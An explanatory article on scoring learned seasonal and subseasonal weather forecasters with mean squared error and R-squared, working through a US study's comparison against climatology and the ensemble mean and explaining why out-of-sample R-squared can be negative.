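# Judging a learned seasonal forecaster against climatology and the ensemble mean with R-squared and mean squared error

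## What is a learned seasonal forecaster compared with, and how is its error measured?

A seasonal forecast estimates the average weather over a coming month or season, such as how warm the winter will be or how much rain will fall between March and May. A subseasonal forecast estimates it for a week or month about two to eight weeks ahead. Since the 1990s, most forecast centres have produced these estimates with physics-based models, which are programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere and ocean forward in time. A learned seasonal forecaster is instead a statistical or neural model fitted to past data. Researchers usually judge it by comparing its squared error with that of two simpler forecasts. These are climatology, which is the historical average for the time of year, and the ensemble mean, which is the average of many runs of a physics-based model.

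### What there is to predict

Long-range forecasts predict averages over a period because no one can forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual standard at these ranges, issues subseasonal forecasts up to 46 days ahead and seasonal forecasts mostly up to seven months ahead. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, the averaging period lengthens as forecasts reach further ahead, typically from a week for subseasonal forecasts to a month or a season for seasonal ones. Even these averages are only partly predictable, because chaos in the atmosphere rules out an exact prediction of a single month's mean temperature, according to *Seasonal forecast*, a guide from the Global Wildfire Information System.

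Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow as a forecast runs. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early global model doubled every five days, or grew about sevenfold in two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting to an extrapolation from that result.

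After that, predictability comes mostly from parts of the Earth that change slowly, such as the ocean, sea ice, snow and soil moisture. These can shift the average weather, though they don't determine the weather on a given day. ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017) gives the example of March-to-May rainfall in the Nordeste region of Brazil, which depends on sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific and Atlantic. At two to six weeks, most of the information in the starting state has gone and the influence of the ocean and land is still weak, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the announcement of a new learned model. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, use the field's name for this range, a "predictability desert".

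The signal at seasonal range can be weak. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, evaluated the December-to-February forecasts that SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system, made each November from 2004 to 2024. After they removed the long-term warming trend, the correlation between forecast and observed temperature anomalies (departures from the usual value) was 0.74 in the tropics and 0.28 in the northern extratropics. The square of 0.28 is about 0.08, so even a perfectly scaled forecast with that correlation would have a mean squared error only about 8 percent lower than forecasting the average every year.

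The two-week limit is less settled than it used to be. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a neural weather model, and adjusted the starting state of each forecast until the forecast matched what later happened. Forecasts from the adjusted states kept some skill for 33 days. The adjustment requires knowing the outcome, though, and it is an open question whether anyone could find such states in real time. There is also some reason to doubt what neural models reveal about the real atmosphere's limits. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, which the researchers attribute to training data that leave out small and fast motions. Two weeks remains a reasonable working figure for forecasts issued today.

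### Three kinds of learned forecaster

Some learned forecasters correct a physics-based forecast. In *Beyond Ensemble Averages*, Orlova, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave their models 24 runs of the US forecasting system NCEP-CFSv2 and recent observations of variables such as temperature, rainfall, pressure and humidity. The models included linear regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and a convolutional neural network (which treats each weather map as an image). Two weeks before each month began, the models predicted its average temperature or rainfall at 3,274 places in the contiguous United States.

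In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) correct the forecast probabilities instead of a single number. One component of their system learns the input model's recurring errors by place and date, and another blends the forecast with recent weather and climatology. The system averages their outputs to produce the final forecast. The input model can be learned or physics-based.

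Other forecasters predict the average for the target period directly from observations, without using a physics-based forecast or predicting the weather for the days in between. In *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecasting via Machine Learning*, He, Li and colleagues (2020) compared ten such methods over the US mainland. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did best.

In the remaining approach, a learned weather model predicts the atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead, takes its own output as the next input, and repeats this for weeks or months. Researchers then average the simulated weather. An early system of this type, from *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021), beat the calendar-date average at four to six weeks, though its skill was low.

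Each forecast step adds error, so step length matters considerably. ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS, which began experimental real-time forecasts in late 2026, moves in 24-hour steps and needs about 40 of them to reach week six. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the published versions of another model, Pangu-Weather, the version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days.

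Antonio and colleagues ran GenCast, a model built for forecasts of up to two weeks, from 1 November to the end of February. This took about 240 steps of 12 hours each. GenCast has no ocean model, so they had to supply the sea temperatures. In the version closest to a real forecast, they held the sea-temperature anomalies of 1 November fixed for all four months, and the correlation for winter temperature in the northern extratropics was 0.25. It rose to 0.51 when they used the observed sea temperatures, but no forecaster has those in November. GenCast's high correlations were also largely over the sea, where air temperature follows water temperature.

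### The two baselines

Climatology is a forecast that uses no information about the present year except the date. Orlova and colleagues averaged each calendar month at each place over 1971–2000, so their climatological forecast for Chicago is the same every February. An anomaly is a forecast or observed value minus climatology.

Climatology is a useful baseline because it is just a table of past averages, which anyone with a long enough weather record can compute for any month, years ahead. A learned forecaster should at least beat it. According to Guan and colleagues, however, physics-based ensembles and even the best learned ones routinely do worse than climatology at the longer subseasonal ranges, especially outside the tropics.

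The ensemble mean takes more work to produce than climatology, because a centre has to run its model many times, varying the starting state slightly or starting on different dates. Each run is a member, and together they form the ensemble. SEAS5 has 51 members in its real-time forecasts, and *Implementation of SEAS6* (Stockdale, 2026) gives 101 for its successor. The average of the members usually has a lower squared error than a single member, because some of their errors cancel. A forecast centre already has this average, so a learned corrector has to improve on it to be worth running.

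Raw output from physics-based models can mislead because the models have systematic errors. ECMWF's *Seasonal forecasts and the Copernicus Climate Change Service (C3S)* shows a model that is too cold every year, and more so the further ahead it forecasts. For one region and year, every ensemble member is below the observed normal temperature but above the model's own normal, which indicates a warm season.

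Centres learn a model's own normal by making hindcasts, which are forecasts run from past dates using only information available then. They compare the hindcasts with what happened and can then subtract the average error, which is called debiasing. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) measures each model's anomalies from its own hindcast average at the same lead time. The standard baselines in *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (2021), a benchmark dataset, are climatology, a debiased ensemble, and persistence, which repeats the most recent two-week value.

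A learned forecaster can be flexible enough to memorise the years it has seen, so researchers split the record into three periods. They fit the model's parameters on a training period, choose between versions of the model on a validation period, and score the chosen version on a test period used for neither. Orlova and colleagues trained on the 249 months from January 1985 to September 2005 and validated on the next 63, up to the end of 2010. They did not use the test years, 2011 to 2020, until all other work was complete. ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for AIFS-SUBS. It held out several years because the events that give forecasts skill at this range occur only a few times a year.

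### Mean squared error and skill

The mean squared error (MSE) of a set of N forecasts is

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

where the sum runs over all the forecasts, which may be for different years, different places or both. For temperature the unit is degrees squared. Squaring makes large misses expensive: an error of 3 °C costs nine times as much as an error of 1 °C.

It also determines what the ideal forecast looks like. Suppose that, given everything the forecaster knows, the coming winter could still turn out in many ways, with mean m and variance v. The expected squared error of a forecast f is then

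v + (f − m)²

The forecaster cannot reduce v, so the best choice is f = m. Beucler and colleagues point out that this is why a model trained on squared error learns the mean of the possible outcomes and produces smooth forecasts. If the forecaster's inputs contain no useful information about the coming winter, m is the long-run average for the season. A good learned forecaster will therefore stay close to climatology much of the time, and its score will often be close to climatology's.

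An MSE of 2.4 means little on its own, since winters vary far more in Minnesota than in Florida. The skill score puts it in proportion:

skill = 1 − (MSE of the forecast / MSE of the reference)

*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Lima, Koukoula and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, which uses climatology as the reference and works for any error measure whose perfect value is zero. R-squared has the same form, but studies use different averages as the reference.

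### Five winters by hand

In this invented example, a town's winter temperature averaged 2 °C over the past thirty years. The table gives the observed temperature for each of the next five winters and three forecasts of it, in °C, with the squared error in parentheses.

| Winter | Outcome | Climatology | Ensemble mean | Learned forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 3 (0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 (1) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) |
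| 3 | 4 | 2 (4) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| 4 | 2 | 2 (0) | 0 (4) | 3 (1) |
| 5 | 5 | 2 (9) | 2 (9) | 2 (9) |
| Sum of squared errors | | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| MSE | | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Skill against climatology | | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The learned forecaster's skill is 1 − 2.4/3.0 = 0.20, so its mean squared error is 20 percent smaller than climatology's. The square root of the MSE, a rough measure of the typical error in degrees, falls proportionally less, from 1.73 °C to 1.55 °C.

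A forecast would score 1 only if it predicted the exact temperature in all five winters. Climatology scores 0 because it is the reference, but any other forecast with an MSE of 3.0 would also score 0, even one that was very accurate in some winters and very inaccurate in others. The ensemble mean scores −0.20 because its MSE is 20 percent larger than climatology's. The score has no lower limit. An MSE of 6 would give −1, and an MSE of 30 would give −9.

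A forecast with a negative score can still contain information. The ensemble mean correctly predicted that winter 3 would be warmer than usual and winter 2 colder. But it was 1.6 °C too cold on average, and that constant error accounts for 1.6² = 2.56 of its MSE of 3.6.

Winter 5 strongly influences these results. All three forecasts missed it by 3 °C, and that miss accounts for three quarters of the learned forecaster's total squared error. If the learned forecaster had predicted 3 °C instead of 2 °C for that winter, its skill would have been 0.53.

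The score depends just as much on the reference. The same learned forecaster scores 1 − 2.4/3.6 = 0.33 against the ensemble mean, compared with 0.20 against climatology. Climatology would score 0.17 against the ensemble mean. A forecaster with an MSE of 3.3 would score 0.08 against the ensemble mean and −0.10 against climatology, so its makers could truthfully report an improvement on the physics-based model even though the town would have done better with its thirty-year average.

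## What did one full comparison over the United States find?

Orlova and colleagues scored learned forecasters, climatology and the ensemble mean on the same months and places, and reported both R-squared and mean squared error. They first posted the study in 2022 and published it in *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* in 2024. The study is a good worked example, but its models are no longer the best available. They mention learned weather models such as GenCast and Pangu-Weather only as a direction for future work.

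### Data and inputs

To forecast February, the models used information available on 15 January. Each of the 3,274 places is one cell of a one-degree grid.

The US forecast centre runs CFSv2 four times a day on every fifth day, so the model's 24 ensemble members come from six start dates spread over 25 days. Forecasters call this a lagged ensemble. Newer members are usually more accurate because they start closer to the month they predict. The dataset orders the members by start time, so a learned model can treat older and newer ones differently.

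The researchers used hindcast members for training and validation. They tested on the forecasts that CFSv2 produced in real time from April 2011 to December 2020, a total of 117 months.

The full set of inputs has 65 numbers for each place and month. Of these, 24 are the ensemble members, four are other weather variables from two months before the target month, and five are values of the target variable from two, three, four, 12 and 24 months before. Another eight summarise sea surface temperatures, and the remaining 24 encode latitude and longitude. For temperature forecasts, the researchers left out the sea surface temperatures because they had made validation scores worse.

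### The forecasters

Orlova and colleagues treated four forecasters as baselines:

- Climatology is the 1971–2000 monthly average.
- The ensemble mean is the plain average of the 24 members, without debiasing.
- The baseline linear regression predicts the outcome from the 24 members, with separate weights for each place.
- The baseline stack, which the paper reports only for rainfall, is a model that learns how to combine the other three baselines.

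The other four are the learned models that the study set out to test:

- Linear regression on all features adds past observations to the members, again with separate weights for each place.
- The random forest is a single model for all places, with location among its inputs.
- The U-Net is the convolutional network, and it forecasts the whole map of the United States at once.
- The learned stack is a small neural network that combines the forecasts of the linear regression, the random forest and the U-Net.

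A stack's combiner would give the component models too much weight if it were fitted to data they had memorised. The researchers therefore trained the three models on half of the training data and fitted the combiner to their forecasts for the other half. They then retrained the three models on all the training data.

### How the study calculates R-squared

At each place, R-squared compares the forecaster's squared errors with the spread of the outcomes around their own average:

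R² = 1 − Σ (outcome − forecast)² / Σ (outcome − average outcome in the test period)²

The outcomes and forecasts are anomalies from the 1971–2000 climatology. Subtracting climatology removes the seasonal cycle from the denominator of R-squared, so a forecaster gets no credit for predicting that July is warmer than January. The researchers reported the mean and median of R-squared across all places. They also calculated the MSE at each place and reported the mean, median and 90th percentile across places.

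The paper's formula appears to contain a misprint. It defines the average in the denominator as the average of the forecasts, while the text describes the average of the outcomes over the test period. The manuscript that Orlova and colleagues prepared for the journal has the same formula. The results show that the text is right. Climatology always forecasts an anomaly of zero, so under the printed formula the numerator and denominator would be identical and climatology would score exactly 0 everywhere, but its mean scores are below zero.

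The researchers also do not specify which kind of anomaly their tables use for the ensemble mean. They considered a second kind for this forecaster, measured from the model's own average in the training period.

### Temperature

| Forecaster | Mean R² | Median R² | Mean MSE (°C²) | Median MSE | 90th-percentile MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | −0.66 | −0.17 | 6.57 | 5.04 | 9.99 |
| Ensemble mean | −0.47 | 0.08 | 5.51 | 3.83 | 9.16 |
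| Linear regression on members | 0.04 | 0.17 | 3.60 | 3.25 | 5.49 |
| Linear regression, all features | 0.05 | 0.16 | 3.57 | 3.33 | 5.41 |
| U-Net | 0.01 | 0.18 | 3.65 | 3.38 | 5.31 |
| Random forest | 0.16 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 2.99 | 4.63 |
| Learned stack | 0.18 | 0.27 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 4.56 |

The learned stack did best in every column. Its mean MSE was 53 percent lower than climatology's and 44 percent lower than the ensemble mean's. Its typical error was 1.8 °C, compared with about 2.6 °C for climatology. It also did better in the worst cases, with a 90th-percentile MSE less than half of climatology's.

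A simple model achieved most of this gain. Linear regression on the members alone cut MSE from the ensemble mean's 5.51 to 3.60, four fifths of the reduction the learned stack achieved. Adding past observations to the regression barely changed its error. The random forest, the stack's best component, came within 2 percent of the stack's MSE by itself.

In parts of the West, Texas, Florida and Georgia, every forecaster tended to have a negative R-squared.

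### Rainfall

| Forecaster | Mean R² | Median R² | Mean MSE (mm²) | Median MSE | 90th-percentile MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | −0.06 | −0.01 | 2.33 | 1.59 | 4.96 |
| Ensemble mean | −0.08 | 0.01 | 2.19 | 1.55 | 4.57 |
| Linear regression on members | −0.11 | −0.07 | 2.26 | 1.54 | 4.72 |
| Baseline stack | 0.00 | 0.04 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 4.55 |
| Linear regression, all features | −0.33 | −0.25 | 2.71 | 1.91 | 5.45 |
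| U-Net | −0.10 | −0.01 | 2.18 | 1.44 | 4.62 |
| Random forest | −0.11 | −0.01 | 2.17 | 1.48 | 4.45 |
| Learned stack | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.07 | 1.42 | 4.38 |

Rainfall is much harder to predict. The learned stack again had the lowest errors, but its mean MSE was only 11 percent below climatology's and about 5 percent below the ensemble mean's. The U-Net and the random forest had almost the same mean MSE as the ensemble mean. A stack of the three simple baselines had a mean MSE of 2.15, about a third of the way from the ensemble mean's to the learned stack's, and the same median R-squared as the learned stack.

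The best forecaster also varied by region. The baseline stack had better R-squared scores in California, while the learned stack did better in New Mexico, Minnesota and Utah.

In February 2016, for example, climatology's rainfall MSE across the country was 1.13. One ensemble member had an MSE of 4.21, and averaging all 24 members reduced that to 1.38, which was still worse than climatology. The random forest had an MSE of 1.45. The learned stack had the lowest MSE that month at 1.08, slightly lower than climatology's.

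For rainfall, linear regression on all features had a higher reported error than climatology, but there is some doubt about its score. According to the text, this regression had no location inputs, but an appendix gives 2.71 for a version with them and 2.29 for a version without. The difference is odd because location is constant at any one place, so it should not affect a regression fitted separately at each place.

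### Other checks

The ranking of the learned models changed between validation and test. On the validation months, linear regression on all features had a temperature MSE of 2.14, ahead of the U-Net at 2.26 and the random forest at 2.33. On the test months, the random forest had 3.17, linear regression 3.57 and the U-Net 3.65. Choosing among these three by validation error would therefore have missed the model that did best on the test months. All three errors were also considerably higher on the test months. After looking more closely at Texas and Florida, the researchers suggest that the changing climate and the switch from hindcasts to real-time forecasts may both have contributed to worse forecasts in those states.

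To check whether the results depended on CFSv2, Orlova and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 11-member ensemble from NASA's Global Modeling and Assimilation Office (NASA-GMAO), testing on January 2011 to January 2018. The learned stack still had the lowest error for temperature, with a mean MSE of 2.94, compared with 4.82 for the ensemble mean and 6.49 for climatology. Its mean R-squared was 0.21.

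The rainfall result did not hold with this ensemble. The three mean MSEs were 2.14, 2.13 and 2.09, and the researchers conclude that no forecaster using the ensemble significantly beat climatology. Climatology had the highest mean R-squared, at −0.07 compared with −0.08 for the stack. The study's evidence for learned rainfall forecasts therefore comes from only one ensemble.

The researchers also trained models to predict the 90th percentile, the value that the coming month should exceed only one time in ten. They scored these forecasts with a loss suited to percentiles instead of squared error. With the CFSv2 members, the learned stack's average loss was 51 percent lower for temperature and 7 percent lower for rainfall than the loss from using the historical 90th percentile. These reductions are close to those in MSE.

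A simpler task was to predict whether a month would fall in the low, middle or high third of the 1971–2000 record. For temperature, the stack was right 58 percent of the time and the ensemble mean 45 percent. For rainfall, the figures were 44 and 38 percent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but that is a low baseline for temperature because always answering "high" could do better in a warming climate.

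### Does a model need every member, or only the mean?

Earlier learned forecasters usually took the ensemble mean as one input and ignored the separate members. Orlova and colleagues tested whether this loses useful information. They trained each model with the ensemble in five forms and left the other inputs unchanged. Each cell in the table below gives the mean MSE for rainfall and then for temperature.

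| Form of the ensemble | Linear regression | U-Net | Random forest | Learned stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 2.59 / 3.55 | 2.76 / 3.77 | 2.36 / 3.57 | 2.28 / 3.43 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 2.61 / 3.59 | 2.65 / 4.61 | 2.32 / 3.56 | 2.26 / 3.30 |
| Members in random order | 2.84 / 3.95 | 2.77 / 4.75 | 2.29 / 3.65 | 2.25 / 3.47 |
| Members sorted by value | 2.87 / 3.87 | 2.78 / 6.51 | 2.30 / 3.44 | 2.24 / 3.70 |
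| Members by starting time | 2.71 / 3.57 | 2.18 / 3.65 | 2.17 / 3.17 | 2.07 / 3.11 |

For both rainfall and temperature, the learned stack's error was about 9 percent lower when it used all the ensemble members in their usual order than when it used only the ensemble mean. Linear regression was the exception and did slightly better with the mean. The researchers attribute this to the large variation among members, which can make a linear fit worse.

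For rainfall, the way the learned models receive the ensemble decides whether they beat the ensemble mean. The ensemble mean had an MSE of 2.19. Every learned model that received only the mean did worse, even though it also had past observations, and so did every model that received the members in random or sorted order. For temperature, the choice matters much less, because even the weakest version of the stack had an MSE of 3.70, far below the ensemble mean's 5.51.

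The benefit does not seem to come from the ensemble's spread, since adding the standard deviation made little difference to most models. The order of the members matters more. Shuffling them separately for each month raised errors for all four models. The shuffling preserved every forecast map but removed the link between a member's position in the list and its age. The researchers think the models had learned which members were more reliable, which fits the fact that newer members are usually more accurate.

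The researchers also tried averaging only the members that had done best at each place during training. In the test period, this gave no significant improvement over the full ensemble mean, however many members they kept.

Sorting the members by value at each place hurt the U-Net most, especially for temperature. After sorting, a map of the lowest values mixes values from different members at neighbouring places, so it no longer shows a weather pattern that any one member predicted.

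One entry in the paper's version of this comparison is almost certainly wrong. For the U-Net with the mean and standard deviation, the paper gives a temperature R-squared of 0.19 and an MSE of 4.61. That R-squared is higher than the learned stack's 0.18, even though the MSE is almost 50 percent larger. A minus sign is probably missing. In the accepted manuscript by Orlova and colleagues, the next row has an R-squared of 0.29 and an MSE of 4.75, but the September 2024 preprint gives that R-squared as −0.29. Another U-Net in the same paper has an MSE of 4.47 and an R-squared of −0.21.

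### Three puzzles in the results

Climatology has a negative R-squared for both variables, −0.06 for rainfall and −0.66 for temperature. In the invented example of five winters it scored exactly 0 because it was the reference. Here the reference is the average for the test period instead, but that alone does not explain why climatology scores so much lower for temperature than for rainfall.

The two measures also rank the rainfall forecasts differently. The ensemble mean has a lower mean MSE than climatology (2.19 compared with 2.33) but a worse mean R-squared (−0.08 compared with −0.06). The U-Net and the random forest also have a lower mean MSE and a worse mean R-squared than climatology. Both measures use the same squared errors at each place, so the difference in ranking must come from how they combine the places.

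The ensemble mean's temperature forecasts had a mean R-squared of −0.47 and a median of 0.08. They therefore beat the test-period average at more than half of the 3,274 places, although the mean R-squared suggests they were much worse.

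## Why can R-squared be negative, and what does a negative score mean?

R-squared is negative when a forecast's squared errors add up to more than those from forecasting the average outcome every time. The R-squared taught in introductory statistics courses cannot be negative, as the word "squared" suggests, but forecast studies use the same name for a different quantity.

### Two quantities with one name

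In the textbook case, a researcher fits a linear regression and calculates R-squared on the same data. Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. Setting every slope to zero and the intercept to the average outcome would give an R-squared of 0, so the fitted regression cannot score below 0. Least squares also leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the fitted values. As Tipton explains in *Designing for Prediction* (2026), this is why R-squared equals the squared correlation between fitted and actual values. Both results require that the regression include an intercept and be scored on the data used to fit it.

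*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) gives the range of R-squared as 0 to 1 for data used in fitting and minus infinity to 1 for new data. The paper treats R-squared on new data as a comparison between the prediction model and a model that always predicts the training average, so a negative score means the prediction model did worse than that average. Hydrologists use essentially the same score to evaluate models of river flow and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.

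Some studies also use the name R-squared for the squared correlation, which stays between 0 and 1 even on new data. Readers therefore have to check which formula each study used before comparing their scores.

### Correlation, amplitude and bias

In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of splitting the score into three parts. It starts from the error of a single forecast, which is the forecast's average error (the bias) plus the difference between two departures: the forecast's from its own average, and the outcome's from the average outcome. Squaring this and averaging over all the forecasts gives

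MSE = bias² + s² + σ² − 2rsσ

where s is the standard deviation of the forecasts, σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and r is the correlation between them. The cross terms involving the bias vanish because the departures average zero.

Forecasting the test-period average every time has an MSE of σ². Dividing by σ² and writing k for the amplitude ratio s/σ gives

R² = 1 − MSE/σ² = 2rk − k² − (bias/σ)²

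Adding and subtracting r² turns this into Murphy's form:

R² = r² − (r − k)² − (bias/σ)²

The first term, the squared correlation, raises the score when forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. The second lowers the score when forecasts vary too much or too little, given their correlation with the outcomes. The third lowers it when forecasts are too high or too low on average. Because only the first term can raise the score, R-squared on new data never exceeds the squared correlation. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, therefore describe the squared anomaly correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill.

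Forecast centres use this split routinely. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, which sets common rules for scoring seasonal forecasts, requires all three terms at each grid point. The WMO version has a small fourth term because its climatology leaves out the year being scored. The software package climpred has a built-in function for the three-term version.

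The three terms change how we interpret the invented example of five winters, where the outcomes had an average of 3 °C and a variance of 2.

| Forecaster | r | k | Bias (°C) | r² | (r − k)² | (bias/σ)² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | – | 0 | −1.0 | – | – | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.69 | 0.72 | −1.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 1.28 | −0.80 |
| Learned forecaster | 0.00 | 0.35 | −0.4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.20 |

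All three scores are negative because the reference is now the average of the five winters. Climatology is a constant forecast with no amplitude, so only bias can lower its score. That bias can arise when the historical average is out of date.

The learned forecaster had a skill of 0.20 against climatology, but its forecasts had zero correlation with the outcomes, so they did not distinguish warm winters from cold ones. It beat climatology only because its forecasts were warmer on average. The ensemble mean had the worst score, even though its forecasts contained the most information about the outcomes. If its makers had known from hindcasts that it ran 1.6 °C too cold, they could have added 1.6 °C to every forecast and scored 0.48, the best of the three.

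### Forecasts that vary too much

Bias is the simplest cause of a negative score. An unbiased forecast with a positive correlation can still score below zero if it varies too much. Without bias, the score is 2rk − k², where r is the correlation and k is the amplitude ratio. The table gives the score for several values of r and k.

| Amplitude ratio k | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
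| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.3 is typical of a weak but useful seasonal signal. If forecasts with that correlation have the same standard deviation as the outcomes, R-squared is −0.40. If their standard deviation is 60 percent of the outcomes', R-squared is zero, the same as always predicting the average. At 30 percent, it reaches its maximum of 0.09. Most of the variation in such forecasts is unrelated to the outcomes, and all of that unrelated variation adds to the squared error.

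In general, the score is positive only when k is between zero and 2r, and highest when k equals r. A forecast that varies as much as the outcomes therefore needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the average. WMO gives the same threshold for unbiased forecasts with the observed amplitude. ECMWF (2015) also says that a forecast with an anomaly correlation of 50 percent has the same error as a climatological forecast.

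Many seasonal forecasts are below that threshold. SEAS5's correlation for winter temperature in the northern extratropics is 0.28. At that correlation, an unbiased forecast would have an R-squared of −0.44 at full amplitude and 0.08 at the right amplitude.

Persistence shows the effect clearly because the anomalies it repeats are about as large as the outcomes, so k is close to 1 and the score is roughly 2r − 1. WMO advises against ever using ordinary persistence as a standard for squared-error scores because it is so easy to beat. It prefers damped persistence, which multiplies the latest anomaly by its past correlation with the anomaly that followed. With a correlation of 0.3, damping raises the score from −0.40 to 0.09 without adding any information.

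The same correction works for any forecast if r and k are known. Multiplying the forecast's anomalies by r/k makes the new amplitude ratio equal to r. When k is larger than r, this shrinks the forecast towards the average.

Sometimes the forecast anomalies need to be made larger instead. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, describe ensembles whose mean correlates better with observations than with the ensemble's own members, so the real world seems more predictable than the model's ensemble would indicate. If the members vary as much as the outcomes, this corresponds to an ensemble mean with r above k. With r = 0.5 and k = 0.2, for example, the score is 0.16, and making the anomalies two and a half times larger would raise it to 0.25. Anomalies that are too small lower the score, but they don't make it negative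 if the forecast is unbiased.

### The cost of fitting noise

Training can make a learned forecaster's predictions vary too much. Suppose none of its predictors is related to the outcome. Their correct coefficients are then all zero, but least squares will fit chance patterns in the training data and give them nonzero coefficients. These coefficients improve the fit to the training data but add random variation to forecasts on new data.

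Tipton works out the average cost when a regression predicts each case after fitting to all the others. The calculation uses leverage, which measures how strongly a case's own outcome pulls its fitted value. The leverages of the n cases always add up to the number of coefficients, which is p predictors plus one intercept. A case with leverage h adds h/(1 − h) times the noise variance to the expected error. If all cases have equal leverage, h is (p + 1)/n and the cost is

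(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

With no true signal, a seasonal forecaster with 30 past winters and five predictors would have an R-squared of roughly −6/24, or −0.25. In Tipton's simulations, R-squared fell as low as −29 when regressions had almost as many coefficients as cases.

The formula gives a rough idea of what to expect from the US rainfall regressions, though this calculation is not from either paper. The calculation assumes that the inputs contain no information about rainfall, that the 249 training months are independent and equally noisy, that leverage is even, and that the test months resemble the training months.

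| Regression for rainfall | Predictors | Expected R² from noise alone | Observed mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble members | 24 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Members, past observations and sea temperatures | 41 | −0.20 | −0.33 |

The same two regressions would appear to explain about 10 and 17 percent of the variance in their training months, even if their inputs were pure noise.

The exact agreement in the first row is partly luck, because any real information in the members would raise the score and uneven leverage would lower it. Tipton found that skewed predictors reduced a design's efficiency to about 0.75 in an example with 100 cases and ten predictors, and that skewed, correlated predictors reduced it to 0.55. The actual penalty is the simple formula's penalty divided by the efficiency. Monthly rainfall is skewed and ensemble members resemble one another, so the actual penalty in the US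 study was probably larger than the simple formula gives. An efficiency of 0.6, for example, would turn the expected −0.20 into −0.34.

The number of predictors cannot fully explain the score in the second row, however. Orlova and colleagues also fitted a regression that replaced the 24 members with their mean, leaving 18 predictors. The formula gives −0.08 for 18 predictors, but the observed score was −0.28. Going from 18 predictors to 41 lowered the score by only another 0.05. The 17 past observations and sea temperatures therefore account for most of the negative score, perhaps because their relationship with rainfall changed between the training and test periods. The score of −0.33 is also uncertain because of the conflicting error in the study's appendix.

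A regression is worthwhile only if the signal exceeds the error added by estimating it. Tipton's formula for the break-even point implies that, with 249 months and even leverage, 24 predictors must truly explain about 10 percent of the variance to match the average, and 41 predictors must explain about 17 percent. The best rainfall forecaster in the US study had a median R-squared of 0.04, so there was probably too little signal for plain least squares. Temperature had more signal, since the regression on all features, with 33 predictors, had a mean R-squared of 0.05 even though noise alone was expected to lower it by about 0.16.

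Shrinking the coefficients during fitting can reduce this error. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty for large coefficients, which loses some signal but reduces noise. Suppose 41 uncorrelated predictors together explain 10 percent of the variance and each contributes a little. Under Tipton's formulas, with 249 cases and even leverage, least squares would score about −0.09. Ridge regression with the best penalty, fitted to the same data, would behave as if it had only about 16 predictors and would score about 0.03, so only ridge regression would beat the average.

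### What a user can conclude from a negative score

Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a forecast calibrated if users can take it at face value. For a forecast of the mean, this requires that whenever the forecast is 4 °C, the outcomes that follow average 4 °C. They split mean squared error into three parts:

MSE = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

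Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. To measure the other two parts, Gneiting and Resin replace each forecast with a corrected value, using the best-fitting curve that never decreases as the forecast rises. Miscalibration is the error that this correction removes. Discrimination is how far the corrected forecast's error falls below that of the average outcome. Their universal coefficient of determination is

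R* = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty

Gneiting and Resin's universal coefficient of determination equals ordinary R-squared for squared error. They call it "universal" because the same formula works for other targets, such as the 90th percentile. They propose it for data used in fitting, where it lies between 0 and 1 under modest conditions. On new data, it is negative when miscalibration exceeds discrimination.

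A negative score means that a user who took the forecasts at face value would have had a lower squared error by using the average instead. The forecast may still distinguish warm months from cold ones, in which case a correction could make it useful. Murphy's terms show which correction to try. Adding or subtracting a constant corrects a large bias, and shrinking or inflating the forecast's variations corrects a wrong amplitude. If the correlation is near zero, neither correction can produce a worthwhile forecast.

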